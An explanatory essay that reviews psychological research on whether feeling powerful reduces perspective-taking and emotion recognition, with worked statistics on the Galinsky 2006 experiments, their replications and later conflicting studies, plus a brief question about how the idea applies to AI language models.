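# Does power make people worse at understanding others, and would it do the same to an AI?

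## What do power, perspective-taking, empathy and motor resonance mean here?

Social psychologists have long studied how power affects the people who hold it. Their best-known proposal is that power makes people worse at understanding others, so that someone who takes charge gradually stops noticing how things look and feel to everyone else. The popular press has also covered the idea. The public radio station KAZU (2013) reported on a study suggesting that power fundamentally changes how the brain operates. Government Executive's *Power Causes Brain Damage* (2017) went further, arguing that leaders gradually lose the mental capacities that helped them rise, especially the ability to read other people.

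That article makes at least four separate claims about powerful people. The first is that they fail to consider how things look from someone else's position. The article's example is a task in which people draw a letter E on their own forehead, facing either themselves or an onlooker. The second is that they are worse at telling what a person in a picture is feeling. The third is about compassion, and the article makes it by quoting the historian Henry Adams, who described power as a tumour that kills its victim's sympathies. The fourth, which draws on the neuroscientist Sukhvinder Obhi, is that the parts of their brains that control movement respond less when they watch someone else move.

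Scholarly writing also groups these claims together. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023) covers compassion, the reading of emotions and the motor system under a single heading, then moves on to differences between social classes. But any of the four claims could be true while the others are false, and grouping them makes it easy to mistake an experiment on one for support for all.

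### Power, status and class

Power is control over resources or outcomes that other people want, so that they depend on the holder more than the holder depends on them. This follows *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), which defines power as asymmetric control over valued resources in social relations. Two business partners who need each other equally have no power over one another, however rich they both are. A manager who hands out places on a prestigious project has power only over the employees who want a place. Someone who assigns the worst tasks also has power, because people want to avoid them. Power shrinks when the weaker party can go elsewhere or the stronger party no longer can, as when one supplier to a dominant manufacturer gains a monopoly.

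Magee and Galinsky deliberately leave influence out of their definition of power. A boss who has never given an order still has power, and researchers who measured power by how well it changes behaviour would confuse it with one of its effects.

Control of this kind is part of a relationship between people, but many experiments study the feeling of being in control, which psychologists call the sense of power. A supervisor who controls twenty people's careers may feel helpless, and a student who has just recalled his year as team captain may feel powerful without controlling anything. Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist whose work is cited throughout the Government Executive article, treats power as a mental state rather than a position. We can apply experiments on this feeling to office-holders only if the feeling has the same effects in the laboratory as real control has outside it.

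Status is the respect and admiration a person has from others. Unlike resources, it depends on other people's opinions, so a person loses it when they change their minds. Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, give the example of a traffic warden, who has a good deal of power over parking but little prestige. A retired surgeon whom former colleagues revere has prestige but little power. In practice each tends to produce the other, since people entrust budgets to those they respect, so the two are hard to separate in real organisations. Papers also define the terms differently. Magee and Galinsky regard power as the more objective of the two, while Farmer and colleagues define status as objective prestige and power as a subjective feeling of control. What an experimenter did to the participants is therefore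 a better guide to what a study tested than the term in its title.

Social class, or socioeconomic status, is a person's standing by income, education and occupation, which is different from power. A well-paid programmer who supervises nobody has high social class but little power over anyone, while a prison guard on a modest wage controls much of a prisoner's day. People of different classes also tend to differ in schooling, neighbourhood and habits, any of which might affect how they respond to others. So a difference between rich and poor participants is at best indirect evidence about power.

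### Viewpoints, emotions, compassion and movement

The terms for understanding other minds are less settled than those for power. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to standardize them by asking a panel of experts from several disciplines to agree on definitions. Of the 45 researchers who took part, 43 put their names to the result, but no definition had unanimous agreement. The broadest term, mentalizing, means attributing any mental state, such as knowledge, intentions or emotions, to oneself or others.

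Perspective-taking is narrower. It means working out what another person sees, knows or thinks. Visual perspective-taking has two levels. Level 1 is working out whether another person can see an object, and level 2 is working out how it looks from their position. For example, you use level 1 to know that the woman across the table can see the number on a card, and level 2 to know that your 6 looks like a 9 to her. A person can be good at perspective-taking and still miss what somebody feels. Someone giving directions by telephone may correctly picture which shopfronts the caller is looking at but not notice the panic in her voice.

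Empathic accuracy is how often a person correctly judges what another feels or thinks. Measuring it requires a right answer, such as the emotion an actor meant to show or the feeling the other person later reports. A person can be accurate without being kind. For example, a skilled fraudster may hear loneliness in a stranger's voice, feel nothing for the stranger, and use the loneliness to cheat them.

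Empathic concern is compassion for someone in distress, and a person can feel it while misjudging what the other person feels. For example, a neighbour who brings food and condolences to a man whose father has died may feel real concern for him without realising that he mainly feels relief.

The word "empathy" can refer to any of these. Quesque and colleagues recommend reserving it for a different experience, sharing another person's feeling while knowing that the feeling is not one's own, and 82.5% of their panel accepted that definition. Sharing a feeling does not guarantee concern for the other person. An airline passenger who catches a neighbor's anxiety, for example, may simply ask to move. Readers who see a headline saying that power destroys empathy therefore have to find out which of these the researchers measured.

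Motor resonance is the rise in activity in a person's motor system when they watch someone else move. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014), in *Power changes how the brain responds to others*, describe it as the activation of similar brain networks when a person acts and when the same person watches another act. Researchers detect it by stimulating the brain magnetically, and the observer need not move. Some researchers think motor resonance helps people understand what others are doing and feeling, which is why it appears in articles about empathy, but this is a hypothesis. Someone watching a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball may show motor resonance without knowing what the person squeezing it is thinking, and someone reading a friend's letter can understand the friend's grief without seeing any movement.

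Automatic imitation, a related measure that requires no brain equipment, is people's tendency to respond faster when the movement they have to make matches one they are watching. In the version that Farmer and colleagues describe, participants press a key with the index finger when they see a "1" and with the middle finger when they see a "2", while a hand on the screen lowers one finger or the other. People are usually slower when the hand lowers the finger they don't need to use, and researchers measure this delay in milliseconds. Farmer and colleagues distinguish automatic imitation from behavioural mimicry, which is copying gestures such as face-touching in ordinary conversation, and from facial mimicry, which is copying expressions. Researchers have not settled whether all of these rest on one mechanism.

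### Ability, unprompted use and concern

Suppose a director fails to respond when an assistant is plainly upset. She may lack the ability to model him, that is, to form a picture of what he sees, wants or feels that is good enough to predict what he will do. She may have that ability but not use it unprompted. Or she may have understood at once that he was upset and not cared. These faults look much the same to the assistant, but they have different remedies.

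Research on psychopathy, a personality disorder associated with callousness towards others, led Keysers and Gazzola (2014) to distinguish being able to empathize from being inclined to, in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy*. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reviews one such experiment, in which Meffert and colleagues showed adults with and without psychopathy clips of a hand being hurt, first without instructions and then with the instruction to imagine what the person felt. They also caused the participants the same sort of pain directly, to compare the brain responses. Without the instruction, brain responses to watching pain and feeling it overlapped less in the adults with psychopathy than in the others, but with it the overlap was similar in both groups. People with psychopathy therefore seem able to empathize when asked but less inclined to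 do so otherwise, although the review warns that this interpretation is somewhat speculative because it rests on brain activity alone.

Concern for others needs to be distinguished from understanding or sharing their feelings. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* divides empathy into cognitive, affective and motivational components, which interact but are partly separable. The motivational component is the motivation to care for another's wellbeing. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* mentions early descriptions of highly psychopathic people who understood emotional information well but could not use it to guide their behaviour.

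Ability, unprompted use and concern need different tests. To test ability, an experimenter tells people exactly what to judge and preferably rewards them for getting it right. To test unprompted use, the experimenter says nothing about other people's viewpoints and watches whether participants consider them anyway. A test of concern has to measure what people feel or do once they know what someone else thinks or feels. In the Government Executive article, the writer wonders whether the powerful might stop trying to put themselves in others' shoes without losing the ability.

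The same division lets us ask the question about AI. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer and act. It has no muscles, so it has no motor resonance in the human sense. But we can still ask whether it can model a person, whether it does so without being told to, and whether what it finds about that person's interests affects what it does.

### How psychologists induce a feeling of power

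Few powerful people come to a laboratory, and those who do differ from everyone else in many ways besides their power. Experimenters therefore randomly assign ordinary volunteers, often students, to feel powerful or powerless. They usually do this with the form of the recall essay that Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) devised in *From Power to Action*.

Each participant receives a sheet of paper with 19 blank lines. In the high-power version, participants write about a particular incident in which they had power over someone else, describing what happened and how it felt. They are told that power means controlling whether another person gets something they want, or being in a position to evaluate that person. In the low-power version, participants write about an incident in which someone else had that kind of power over them. Participants don't know that others in the session have different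 instructions.

Galinsky and colleagues then added a step to strengthen the effect. Participants who had written about having power decided how to divide lottery tickets for a $300 restaurant coupon between themselves and another participant. Those who had written about lacking power only guessed how the other person would divide them. The experimenters then measured the behaviour they were interested in, which they presented as unrelated. A coder who did not know which group each essay came from also rated how much power it described. This check shows that people followed the instructions, but not whether writing the essay makes them feel or behave like people with power, which is disputed.

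Some studies add a neutral version. In one described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, a third group wrote about what had happened the day before. If high-power writers score below low-power writers on a test, power may have lowered the first group's scores or powerlessness may have raised the second's, and only a neutral group can separate the two effects. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies of power and found that just 17% included all three groups: high-power, low-power and control. About 64% compared only high power with low power, yet more than half of the discussions of those two-group studies attributed the difference to high power.

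Experimenters can also give participants power by assigning them roles. In the first experiment of Galinsky and colleagues, participants filled in a "leadership questionnaire" that supposedly decided who would be manager, but the experimenters assigned the roles at random. The manager was to direct the others in building a Lego model, evaluate them privately, and split a $15 bonus. An assigned role is closer to real power than a memory is, but a manager may act decisively because managers are supposed to, or respond carelessly because planning the work takes up attention. Galinsky and colleagues turned to the essay to avoid both problems. Other experimenters give one participant control over a reward that another wants.

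Researchers can also measure the power people already have, by asking about their rank at work or giving them a questionnaire on their sense of power, but they do this much less often. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) counted 339 studies of how power affects dealings with other people. Experimenters induced power in 82% of them and measured it in 16.5%. The 16.5% includes questionnaires on how powerful people feel, so it somewhat overstates how often researchers measure the power people actually have.

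### Effect sizes, intervals and replications

Studies of these questions use tests with different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common measure, the effect size d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. Suppose low-power writers judge 30 faces correctly on average and high-power writers judge 28, with a standard deviation of 5. The difference is 2, so d is 2/5, or 0.4. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

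A single study gives only an estimate, and the 95% confidence interval shows how precise that estimate is. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. With 40 people in each group, the interval around the d of 0.4 runs from about −0.04 to 0.84, so the data are compatible with either a large effect or none. With 400 in each group, it narrows to roughly 0.26 to 0.54, which rules out zero by the usual standard.

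A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure, normally on more people. A conceptual replication tests the same idea in another way, for example with assigned roles instead of the essay, or voices instead of faces. If a conceptual replication succeeds, that suggests the idea holds beyond one procedure. A failure is harder to interpret, because defenders of the original result can always blame the new method. Direct replications therefore carry particular weight when a finding is disputed.

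## Do people who feel powerful take others' viewpoints less?

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) is the best-known evidence that people who feel powerful take others' viewpoints less. It reports a questionnaire study and four experiments. One experiment was about reading emotions, and the other three tested perspective-taking with two quite different tasks. Other researchers have since repeated both tasks.

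In the questionnaire study, 32 students rated how much power they generally had and how readily they considered other people's viewpoints. Students who reported more power reported less perspective-taking. With so few students, only a correlation stronger than about 0.35 reaches statistical significance, so the strength of any relationship is very uncertain. The cause is also uncertain, because power might make people less considerate, or people who rarely consult others might be quicker to take charge. The ratings also depend on how people see themselves, and a boss who never notices what her staff think may rate herself a good listener. The experiments avoid the problems of causation and self-report by assigning the feeling of power at random and observing what people do.

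### Drawing an E on the forehead

In Experiment 1, 57 students wrote the high-power or the low-power version of the recall essay, and then each drew a capital E on their own forehead. Psychologists call the E self-oriented if its upright stroke is on the student's left, which makes it the right way round from the student's own side but backwards to anyone facing them. They call it other-oriented if the stroke is on the student's right, so that someone facing the student can read it.

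Nobody tells the students to think about an onlooker, so the task measures whether they take another viewpoint unprompted, not whether they can. Most adults could work out how the letter looks from the front if asked. The measure is also crude, because each person gives a single either-or result and things other than viewpoint can affect it. For example, a student who pictures herself in a mirror will draw a self-oriented E, because that version reads correctly in a mirror. Random assignment should spread such students evenly between the groups, but they still make a real difference harder to detect.

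The drawings came out as follows.

| Essay | Self-oriented E | Other-oriented E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High power | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Low power | 4 | 29 | 33 |

Of the high-power writers, 33% drew the E facing themselves, compared with 12% of the low-power writers. The usual way to compare two such groups is the odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't, so the odds of a self-oriented E were 8/16, or 0.5, for high-power writers and 4/29, or about 0.14, for low-power writers. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.6, where 1 would mean no difference.

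To find the 95% confidence interval, statisticians take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 1.29 here. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each count in the table, √(1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/29), or 0.69. More than half of that sum comes from the four low-power students who drew a self-oriented E, so the precision of the result depends mostly on them. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.29 gives a range from −0.06 to 2.63, which converts back to an odds ratio between about 0.9 and 14.

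An interval that wide rules out very little. If 12% of people who feel powerless draw a self-oriented E, the data are compatible with anything from 12% among people who feel powerful, which would be no effect, to 66%, which would be a very large one. If two more of the 33 low-power students had drawn the letter facing themselves, the ratio would have fallen from 3.6 to 2.25.

Galinsky and colleagues based their conclusion on an adjusted regression, which gave a coefficient of −1.51 with a standard error of 0.76. The minus sign depends only on how the researchers coded the groups and the drawings. Without it, the coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio of about 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 20. That interval barely excludes 1, which would mean no difference between the groups, whereas the interval from the raw counts barely includes it.

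### The sarcastic email

Experiments 2a and 2b tested whether people set aside knowledge that someone else lacks. In Experiment 2a, 42 students wrote the recall essay, did two filler tasks and read a story. In the story, they have a poor dinner with a colleague at a fancy restaurant that the colleague's friend recommended. The colleague then emails the friend: "About the restaurant, it was marvelous, just marvelous." The students rated how sincere the friend would think the message was.

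The students know about the bad dinner, so the email is plainly sarcastic to them. The friend doesn't know, and will probably take it as thanks. A student who keeps track of what the friend knows should therefore give a high sincerity rating, while one who assumes the friend also knows about the dinner should give a low one. Unlike the E task, this one asks directly about another person's mind, so a low rating can't come from forgetting that the friend exists. Galinsky and colleagues attributed low ratings to people starting from their own vantage point and adjusting too little for the other person's. But a student may also give a low rating because she thinks the repeated "marvelous" would make any reader suspicious.

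High-power writers gave an average rating of 3.74 and low-power writers 4.84, a difference of d = 0.77 (interval 0.12 to 1.41). Experiment 2b used the email with 51 people, and the d was 0.68. If its two groups were of equal size, the interval is about 0.1 to 1.2.

Experiments this small can easily miss a real effect. Suppose feeling powerful truly lowers the ratings by a d of 0.3. With 21 people in each group, the standard error of d is about √(2/21), or 0.31, and a result is significant only if d is at least about twice that, or 0.62. The measured effect would have to exceed the true one by 0.32, slightly more than one standard error, which happens about one time in six. Any significant result would therefore be more than double the true effect. Two experiments the size of 2a and 2b would both reach significance only about 3% of the time. So either the true effect was much larger than 0.3,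 or the researchers were lucky, or other attempts failed and were not published.

### A replication with nearly 3,000 people

In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated Experiment 2a with about seventy times as many participants. They mainly wanted to test whether students make worse participants at the end of the semester, as many psychologists believe. They repeated ten known findings at 20 universities in the United States and Canada, and with an additional online sample. They chose a mix of classic findings and newer, less certain ones, and chose none because of doubts about a particular researcher. They registered their analysis plan in advance, asked the original authors for materials and advice, and thanked Galinsky and his co-author Ena Inesi for their suggestions.

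Among the 2,969 people who did the email task, high-power writers gave an average rating of 3.75 and low-power writers 3.80. The difference was 0.05 points, compared with 1.10 points in 2006, and the effect size (d) was 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Only one of the 21 samples showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, and the results varied between samples no more than expected by chance.

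A non-significant result does not necessarily contradict a significant one, since both might be imprecise estimates of the same effect. *An open review of Many Labs 3*, a commentary on the project, argues that the proper test is whether the new estimate equals the old one within the margin of error. Here it does not, since the interval from Experiment 2a starts at 0.12 and the new one ends at 0.10. Combining 2a and 2b gives an original estimate of about 0.72. If the original and new experiments measured the same effect, a gap as large as the one between 0.72 and the new estimate of 0.03 would occur by chance less than one time in 500. The gap must have another cause, which may be the circumstances of the experiments or selection, since small experiments that find nothing are less likely to be published.

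In Many Labs 3, both groups' average ratings were close to the 3.74 of the original high-power writers. Only the low-power writers of 2006 were well above that, with an average of 4.84. So if the essay had an effect in 2006, it may have made students who recalled powerlessness unusually careful about what the friend knew, rather than making the others careless. That would fit the common-sense idea that people who need a boss's goodwill learn to read the boss closely. But it is a guess based on about 21 people, and the original students gave higher ratings overall, so they may have differed from the later ones regardless of the essay.

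### The E task again

Many Labs 3 did not include the forehead task. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated it for a conference poster, *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, running a direct replication in person and conceptual replications online with American and British participants. Results leaned in the predicted direction in the online American sample but not in the others. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

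They don't state in the abstract which group's odds they divided by which. If they divided the high-power group's odds by the low-power group's, as in the calculation above, 0.85 means that the high-power writers drew slightly fewer self-oriented letters, the reverse of the prediction. If they divided the other way, the ratio for comparison is 1.18, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.82. Either way, the interval includes 1 and excludes the original 3.6.

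This is weaker evidence against an effect than the email replication. Under the second coding, an odds ratio of 1.8 remains possible, which would raise the share of self-oriented letters from 12% to about 20%. Many psychologists would find a difference of that size interesting. The original experiment was also so imprecise that its interval contains 1.18. Adding the 57 original students to the new samples gives a combined ratio of about 1.0 or 1.3, depending on the coding, and both intervals include 1. The E task therefore gives no good evidence that feeling powerful matters, though it can't rule out a modest effect.

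FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists only the Many Labs 3 test of the email, which it records as a failure. It omits the poster, so its readers will miss the evidence on the letter E.

### Could the replications have missed a real effect?

One possible defence of the original finding is that Many Labs 3 changed the setting. Participants wrote the essay and read about the restaurant during a half-hour session full of unrelated tasks, which might have masked a faint feeling of power. Ebersole and colleagues could check this because they had shuffled the tasks. The power result did not depend on when in the session the power task came, and it looked much the same among people who did that task first. Merely expecting a long session could still have spoiled the effect from the start, but Ebersole and colleagues thought this implausible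 because the expectation would have to interfere as much as the tasks themselves. An earlier project with a similar format had clearly reproduced 10 of 13 findings.

Careless participants are not a convincing explanation either. More than a third of the students failed a difficult check of whether they had read the instructions, but those who passed showed no reliably larger power effect than those who failed. In the same session, the students also showed the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word such as "red" when it appears in blue. This shows that they were following instructions, although the Stroop effect is so strong that it could appear even in conditions where a subtler effect would not.

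Defenders of the effect can always suggest that some unmeasured feature of the new setting suppressed it. *An open review of Many Labs 3* treats such suggestions as ideas for future tests, which deserve less weight as evidence accumulates that results seldom vary much between samples. That seems right for differences between campuses, because the power result hardly varied across them. But comparing campuses can't test anything they all shared, such as working on a computer. Testing whether the computer matters would require running the email task both on a screen and on paper.

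In a more specific defence of the recall essay, Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that it works only when the memory comes easily. People who have to search hard for a time when they had power may conclude that they seldom have any, and so feel no more powerful than before. The researchers asked 202 Americans to describe either two or eight occasions on which they had, or lacked, power. After describing two, high-power writers felt much more confident than low-power writers (d = 1.03). After describing eight, which most people found harder, the difference almost disappeared (d = 0.11).

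Three further experiments measured, rather than manipulated, how easily people recalled the memory. They found a similar pattern for confidence, willingness to defy a landlord who wants a tenant out, and tolerance of speeding to reach an appointment. In two of the three, the essay had no significant effect on average and affected only people who had recalled the memory easily.

If the same were true of perspective-taking, an average close to zero might hide an effect in some people. However, none of the four experiments measured perspective-taking, and their data count against applying the idea to Many Labs 3. Participants generally found it easy to remember having or lacking power, with average ratings above 5 on a 7-point scale, so an ordinary sample should include enough people who recall easily to raise the average. If the effect were 0.77 among those people and zero among everyone else,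 an overall effect of at most 0.10 would mean that no more than about 13% of participants had recalled easily. The average could still be close to zero with more easy recallers if the effect reversed among people who struggled. Lammers and colleagues saw hints of a reversal in two experiments, but they reported that difficulty did not systematically reverse the effect.

They also suggested that students in finals week, worrying about their grades, might find it hard to remember having power. Many Labs 3 had in effect already tested this. Students reported slightly more stress as the semester went on, but neither the time of semester nor the length of their essays made a difference to the power result. Essay length is a better guide to how much effort people made than to how easily they remembered, though. When Lammers and colleagues asked people to recall either two or eight occasions, those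 asked for eight wrote more than twice as much but showed a smaller effect.

The essay may also be weak for nearly everyone. Exercises of this type failed to change how powerful people felt in two of the three experiments in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* (Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues, 2015) found that inducing a feeling of power had little or no effect on motor skills such as golf. If the essay doesn't make people feel powerful, then neither Many Labs 3 nor the 2006 experiments, which used the same essay, reveal much about power. A defender of the original finding has to explain why the essay worked on 42 students in 2006 and not on 2,969 people later.

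The remaining defence is that Many Labs 3 tested only one of several tasks. Ebersole and colleagues accept that their results apply to the procedure they used and not necessarily to the wider theory. This is a fair point about the theory, which covers far more than restaurant emails, but it is weaker as a defence of the 2006 experiments. Experiment 2b used the same email as 2a, so a failure of one casts doubt on the other, and the E task also failed to replicate when Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk repeated it. The only other 2006 evidence on perspective-taking is the questionnaire study of 32 students, which can't separate cause from effect.

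Evidence from other procedures could help the theory, but it is not strong. Florida Tech's *448 Power and Perspective-Taking* summarizes a study in which 100 students described a time when they had more, or less, power than their roommates, then rated how well they understood the roommates' perspective. Among students who recalled having power, those with higher self-esteem reported understanding their roommates better, which does not fit a simple rule that power makes people worse at understanding others. But nobody checked the students' ratings with the roommates. Splitting 100 people by essay and by self-esteem also leaves only about 25 in each group, hardly more than in the 2006 experiments.

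### Being respected and being in charge

Powerful people often also have status, meaning that others respect them, and status may affect perspective-taking differently from power. In *Looking Out From the Top*, Blader, Shirako and Chen (2016) predicted that high status improves perspective-taking, whereas earlier researchers had said that power harms it. This is plausible because status depends on other people's opinions. A senior surgeon who wants to stay admired has reason to notice what her colleagues think, while a landlord with a long list of applicants can collect the rent without knowing or caring what his tenants think of him. Across five studies using several forms of perspective-taking, they found that status and power did have different effects.

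Their finding makes results from the recall essay harder to interpret. A student who writes about captaining a team may remember giving orders, being respected by the other players, or both. If respect made her more attentive to others and power made her less so, the two effects might cancel out and leave an average near zero. This could explain a null result, but it does not explain why the results changed after 2006, because the original students wrote about the same kind of experience and their memories should have mixed power with respect in much the same way.

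A difference between the status and power groups also doesn't establish that power does harm. The same difference would appear if being respected made people more attentive and being in charge had no effect. Telling these possibilities apart requires a neutral group, which neither Experiment 2a nor its replication had.

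## Do powerful people read emotions less accurately?

The remaining experiment in the 2006 paper by Galinsky and colleagues did include a neutral group, and it tested how accurately people recognise emotions. Researchers still rely on it. *How Social Power Affects the Processing of Angry Expressions* cites it as a well-known example of the growing evidence that powerful people read emotions less accurately. Tobore's review of how power corrupts lists only findings that agree with it. Yet several experiments have found that power makes people better at reading emotions, and one of them used much the same essay task and the same test as the 2006 experiment.

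### Twenty-four faces

Seventy students in Experiment 3 wrote either the high-power version of the recall essay or the neutral version, about the previous day. They then labelled 24 photographs of faces as happy, fearful, angry or sad. The photographs came from a standard test, the Diagnostic Analysis of Nonverbal Accuracy (DANVA), in which the correct answer is the emotion the person was posing.

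The high-power writers made 4.54 errors on average, 46% more than the neutral writers' 3.11. Both groups still did well. The high-power writers got 81% of the faces right and the neutral writers 87%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

No students in this experiment recalled being powerless, so they can't have caused the difference, as they could have in the email experiment. If writing about power caused it, it made people less accurate.

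But the high-power and neutral essays differ in more than power. A student who has just relived the day she dropped a friend from the team may still be thinking about it when the faces appear, while a student who described yesterday's lunch probably isn't still thinking about lunch. A low-power group would have helped separate the effect of power from the effect of recalling a vivid memory. If people who recalled being powerless had also done worse than the neutral group, the likely cause would have been the vivid memories rather than power. Without that group, we also can't compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, which is the comparison that matters between a manager and her staff.

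The experiment was also small. If the two groups were equal in size, only a d of about 0.48 or more would have reached significance, and the 95% confidence interval extends nearly that far on either side of the estimate. Many Labs 3 repeated only the email task, so it provides no evidence about the result with faces.

A test with posed faces leaves out most of what makes people hard to read. Suppose an employee learns that a colleague got the job she wanted. She smiles, says she is pleased for him, and goes quiet for the rest of the meeting. To understand her, the manager has to know what she had hoped for, notice the silence and distrust the smile. Participants in the test see a photograph of one unmixed emotion at one moment and choose from four answers. Their attention is also directed to the face, so the test can't detect a manager who would have read it correctly but never looked up.

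Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2013), in *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy*, call recognizing simple expressions a very simplistic measure. They also point out that people's scores on different tests of this kind correlate only weakly, if at all. Someone who reads emotions well in photographs may therefore be only average at judging feelings from a conversation, and power may affect scores on one test but not another.

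### Experiments in which power helped

Three years later, *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* (Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall, 2009) reported four studies with the opposite result. In the first, 76 people interacted in either a high-power or a low-power role. In the second, 134 people completed words related to high power, low power or neither. This technique, called priming, is meant to bring an idea to mind without the person noticing. Participants in both studies then judged people in videotaped interactions. In the third, 96 people recalled a situation in which they had felt high or low power, or wrote a control essay, and then took the DANVA. In all three, high power led to more accurate judgments than low power.

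Two of these studies had neutral groups. *Nonverbal Communication and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations* (Hall, Latu and colleagues, 2013) reports that these groups scored closer to the low-power group than to the high-power group. So it seems that power raised accuracy, rather than powerlessness lowering it. This contradicts Experiment 3, whose neutral group was supposed to settle that question.

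Schmid Mast and colleagues found that feeling respected and proud accounted for part of the benefit. Respect is an aspect of status rather than power, so these results may be weaker evidence about the effects of control over others than they first appear.

In the fourth study, 157 people adopted an egoistic, empathic or neutral style of leadership. Those who thought of themselves as empathic leaders judged others more accurately than those who thought of themselves as egoistic ones. People in the same position of authority can therefore judge others better or worse depending on what they think the position is for. But telling people to lead empathically also encourages them to pay attention to feelings, so the result may be due more to the instruction than to how leaders see their role.

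### Whether the powerful person cares about others

In *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy*, Côté, Kraus and colleagues (2011) started from the idea that power makes people act more in line with their own goals. If so, power should make people who care about others more attentive to them, and have little or no effect on people who don't. They therefore predicted that prosocial orientation, or concern for others' welfare, would be more closely tied to accuracy among the powerful than among the powerless.

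Researchers ran three studies to test whether power strengthens the link between prosocial orientation, or concern for others, and accuracy in reading emotions. In the first, pairs of people talked face to face. The researchers measured prosocial orientation by respiratory sinus arrhythmia, the way heart rate rises and falls with breathing, which is a rather indirect measure. It was more strongly related to accuracy among people who generally felt powerful. In the second study, the researchers induced both power and prosocial orientation, and found that inducing prosocial orientation made people better at judging a stranger's emotions only if they had also been made to feel powerful. In the third, employees filled in a questionnaire on prosocial orientation and took a standard accuracy test, and the two scores were more strongly related among those in high-power positions.

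According to Bombari and colleagues, power made no significant difference on average in the second study. We might expect this result if power helps some people and hinders others. For example, if power led considerate managers to spot two more emotions out of 24 and inconsiderate managers to spot two fewer, a study with equal numbers of each would find no average effect, even though power had changed every manager's score.

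This is an appealing explanation for the contradictory findings, but it is hard to test. To find out whether power affects two kinds of people differently, researchers have to estimate its effect in each group and subtract one from the other. The result has twice the standard error of a single effect estimated in the whole sample, so they need about four times as many participants for the same precision. Three quite different studies agree, which supports Côté's account, but the third can't establish cause because the employees weren't randomly assigned to their jobs.

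### Emotion in the voice

In *Social Power and Recognition of Emotional Prosody*, Uskul, Paulmann and Weick (2016) studied how well people recognize emotions from tone of voice. An actress spoke nonsense sentences, such as "Flotch deraded the downdary snat," so that listeners could judge the emotion only from her tone. She spoke in a neutral tone or one expressing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, surprise or sadness. Each participant heard 196 recordings and chose one of seven labels for each, so guessing would give about 14% correct.

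In the first study, 99 British students filled in a questionnaire on how powerful they generally felt. Each extra point on its seven-point scale was associated with a 1.87 percentage point drop in accuracy. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 3.7 points to almost no difference, so the result only just reached significance. It is also a correlation, so lower accuracy could be making people feel powerful, since those who miss signs of irritation in others may believe that they get their way more often.

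The second study avoids that problem because 115 students wrote either the high-power or the low-power recall essay. The low-power writers identified 73.6% of the tones correctly, and the high-power writers 65.6%. The standard deviations were 9.5 and 12.3, which gives a d of 0.73, with an interval from about 0.35 to 1.11. This is better evidence than Experiment 3 because the sample was larger and the test was about eight times as long.

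The gap was significant for anger, disgust, fear and happiness, but not for sadness, surprise or the neutral tone. Every recording used the same female voice, so the students who scored well may mostly have learned to interpret one actress. In the questionnaire that checked the essay's effect, students reported only how powerful they had felt during the incident they described, not how powerful they felt while listening to the recordings.

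Uskul and colleagues had no neutral group, but the students in their first study took the same test without writing an essay. Their accuracy, averaged over the seven tones, was 73.4%, almost the same as that of the low-power writers. This suggests that the high-power essay lowered scores and the low-power essay had no effect, which agrees with Experiment 3 and disagrees with Schmid Mast and colleagues. The comparison is informal because the researchers didn't randomly assign students to the two studies. Results also vary a good deal between samples of this size. Women outscored men by 2.7 points in the first study, which was not significant, and by 7.6 points in the second.

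### More than 90 studies together

Three contributors to the chapter by Hall and colleagues also carried out a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes from many studies, on whether people higher in a hierarchy perceive others more accurately. It drew on more than 90 studies and included unpublished data and doctoral dissertations as well as journal articles. This partly guards against publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and of researchers to leave other results unpublished. It can't remove the bias entirely, because researchers can only ask for unpublished data they know about.

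The meta-analysis covered several kinds of power: roles and feelings that experimenters induced, rank in organisations, personality dominance and social class. Personality dominance is a habit of asserting oneself, and a person can have it without controlling anything others want. The researchers also looked at judging what people feel or are like separately from remembering what they said or did, and at tests with recordings separately from judgments of a live partner.

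| Kind of power | Task | Result for people with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Induced by experimenters | Remembering others' words | More accurate |
| Induced by experimenters | Judging a live partner | Less accurate, but the method is doubtful |
| Personality dominance, all types | Judging people in recordings | No overall difference |
| Empathic, responsible dominance | Judging people in recordings | More accurate |
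| Egoistic, aggressive dominance | Judging people in recordings | Less accurate, but not significantly |
| Higher social class | Judging people in recordings | More accurate |

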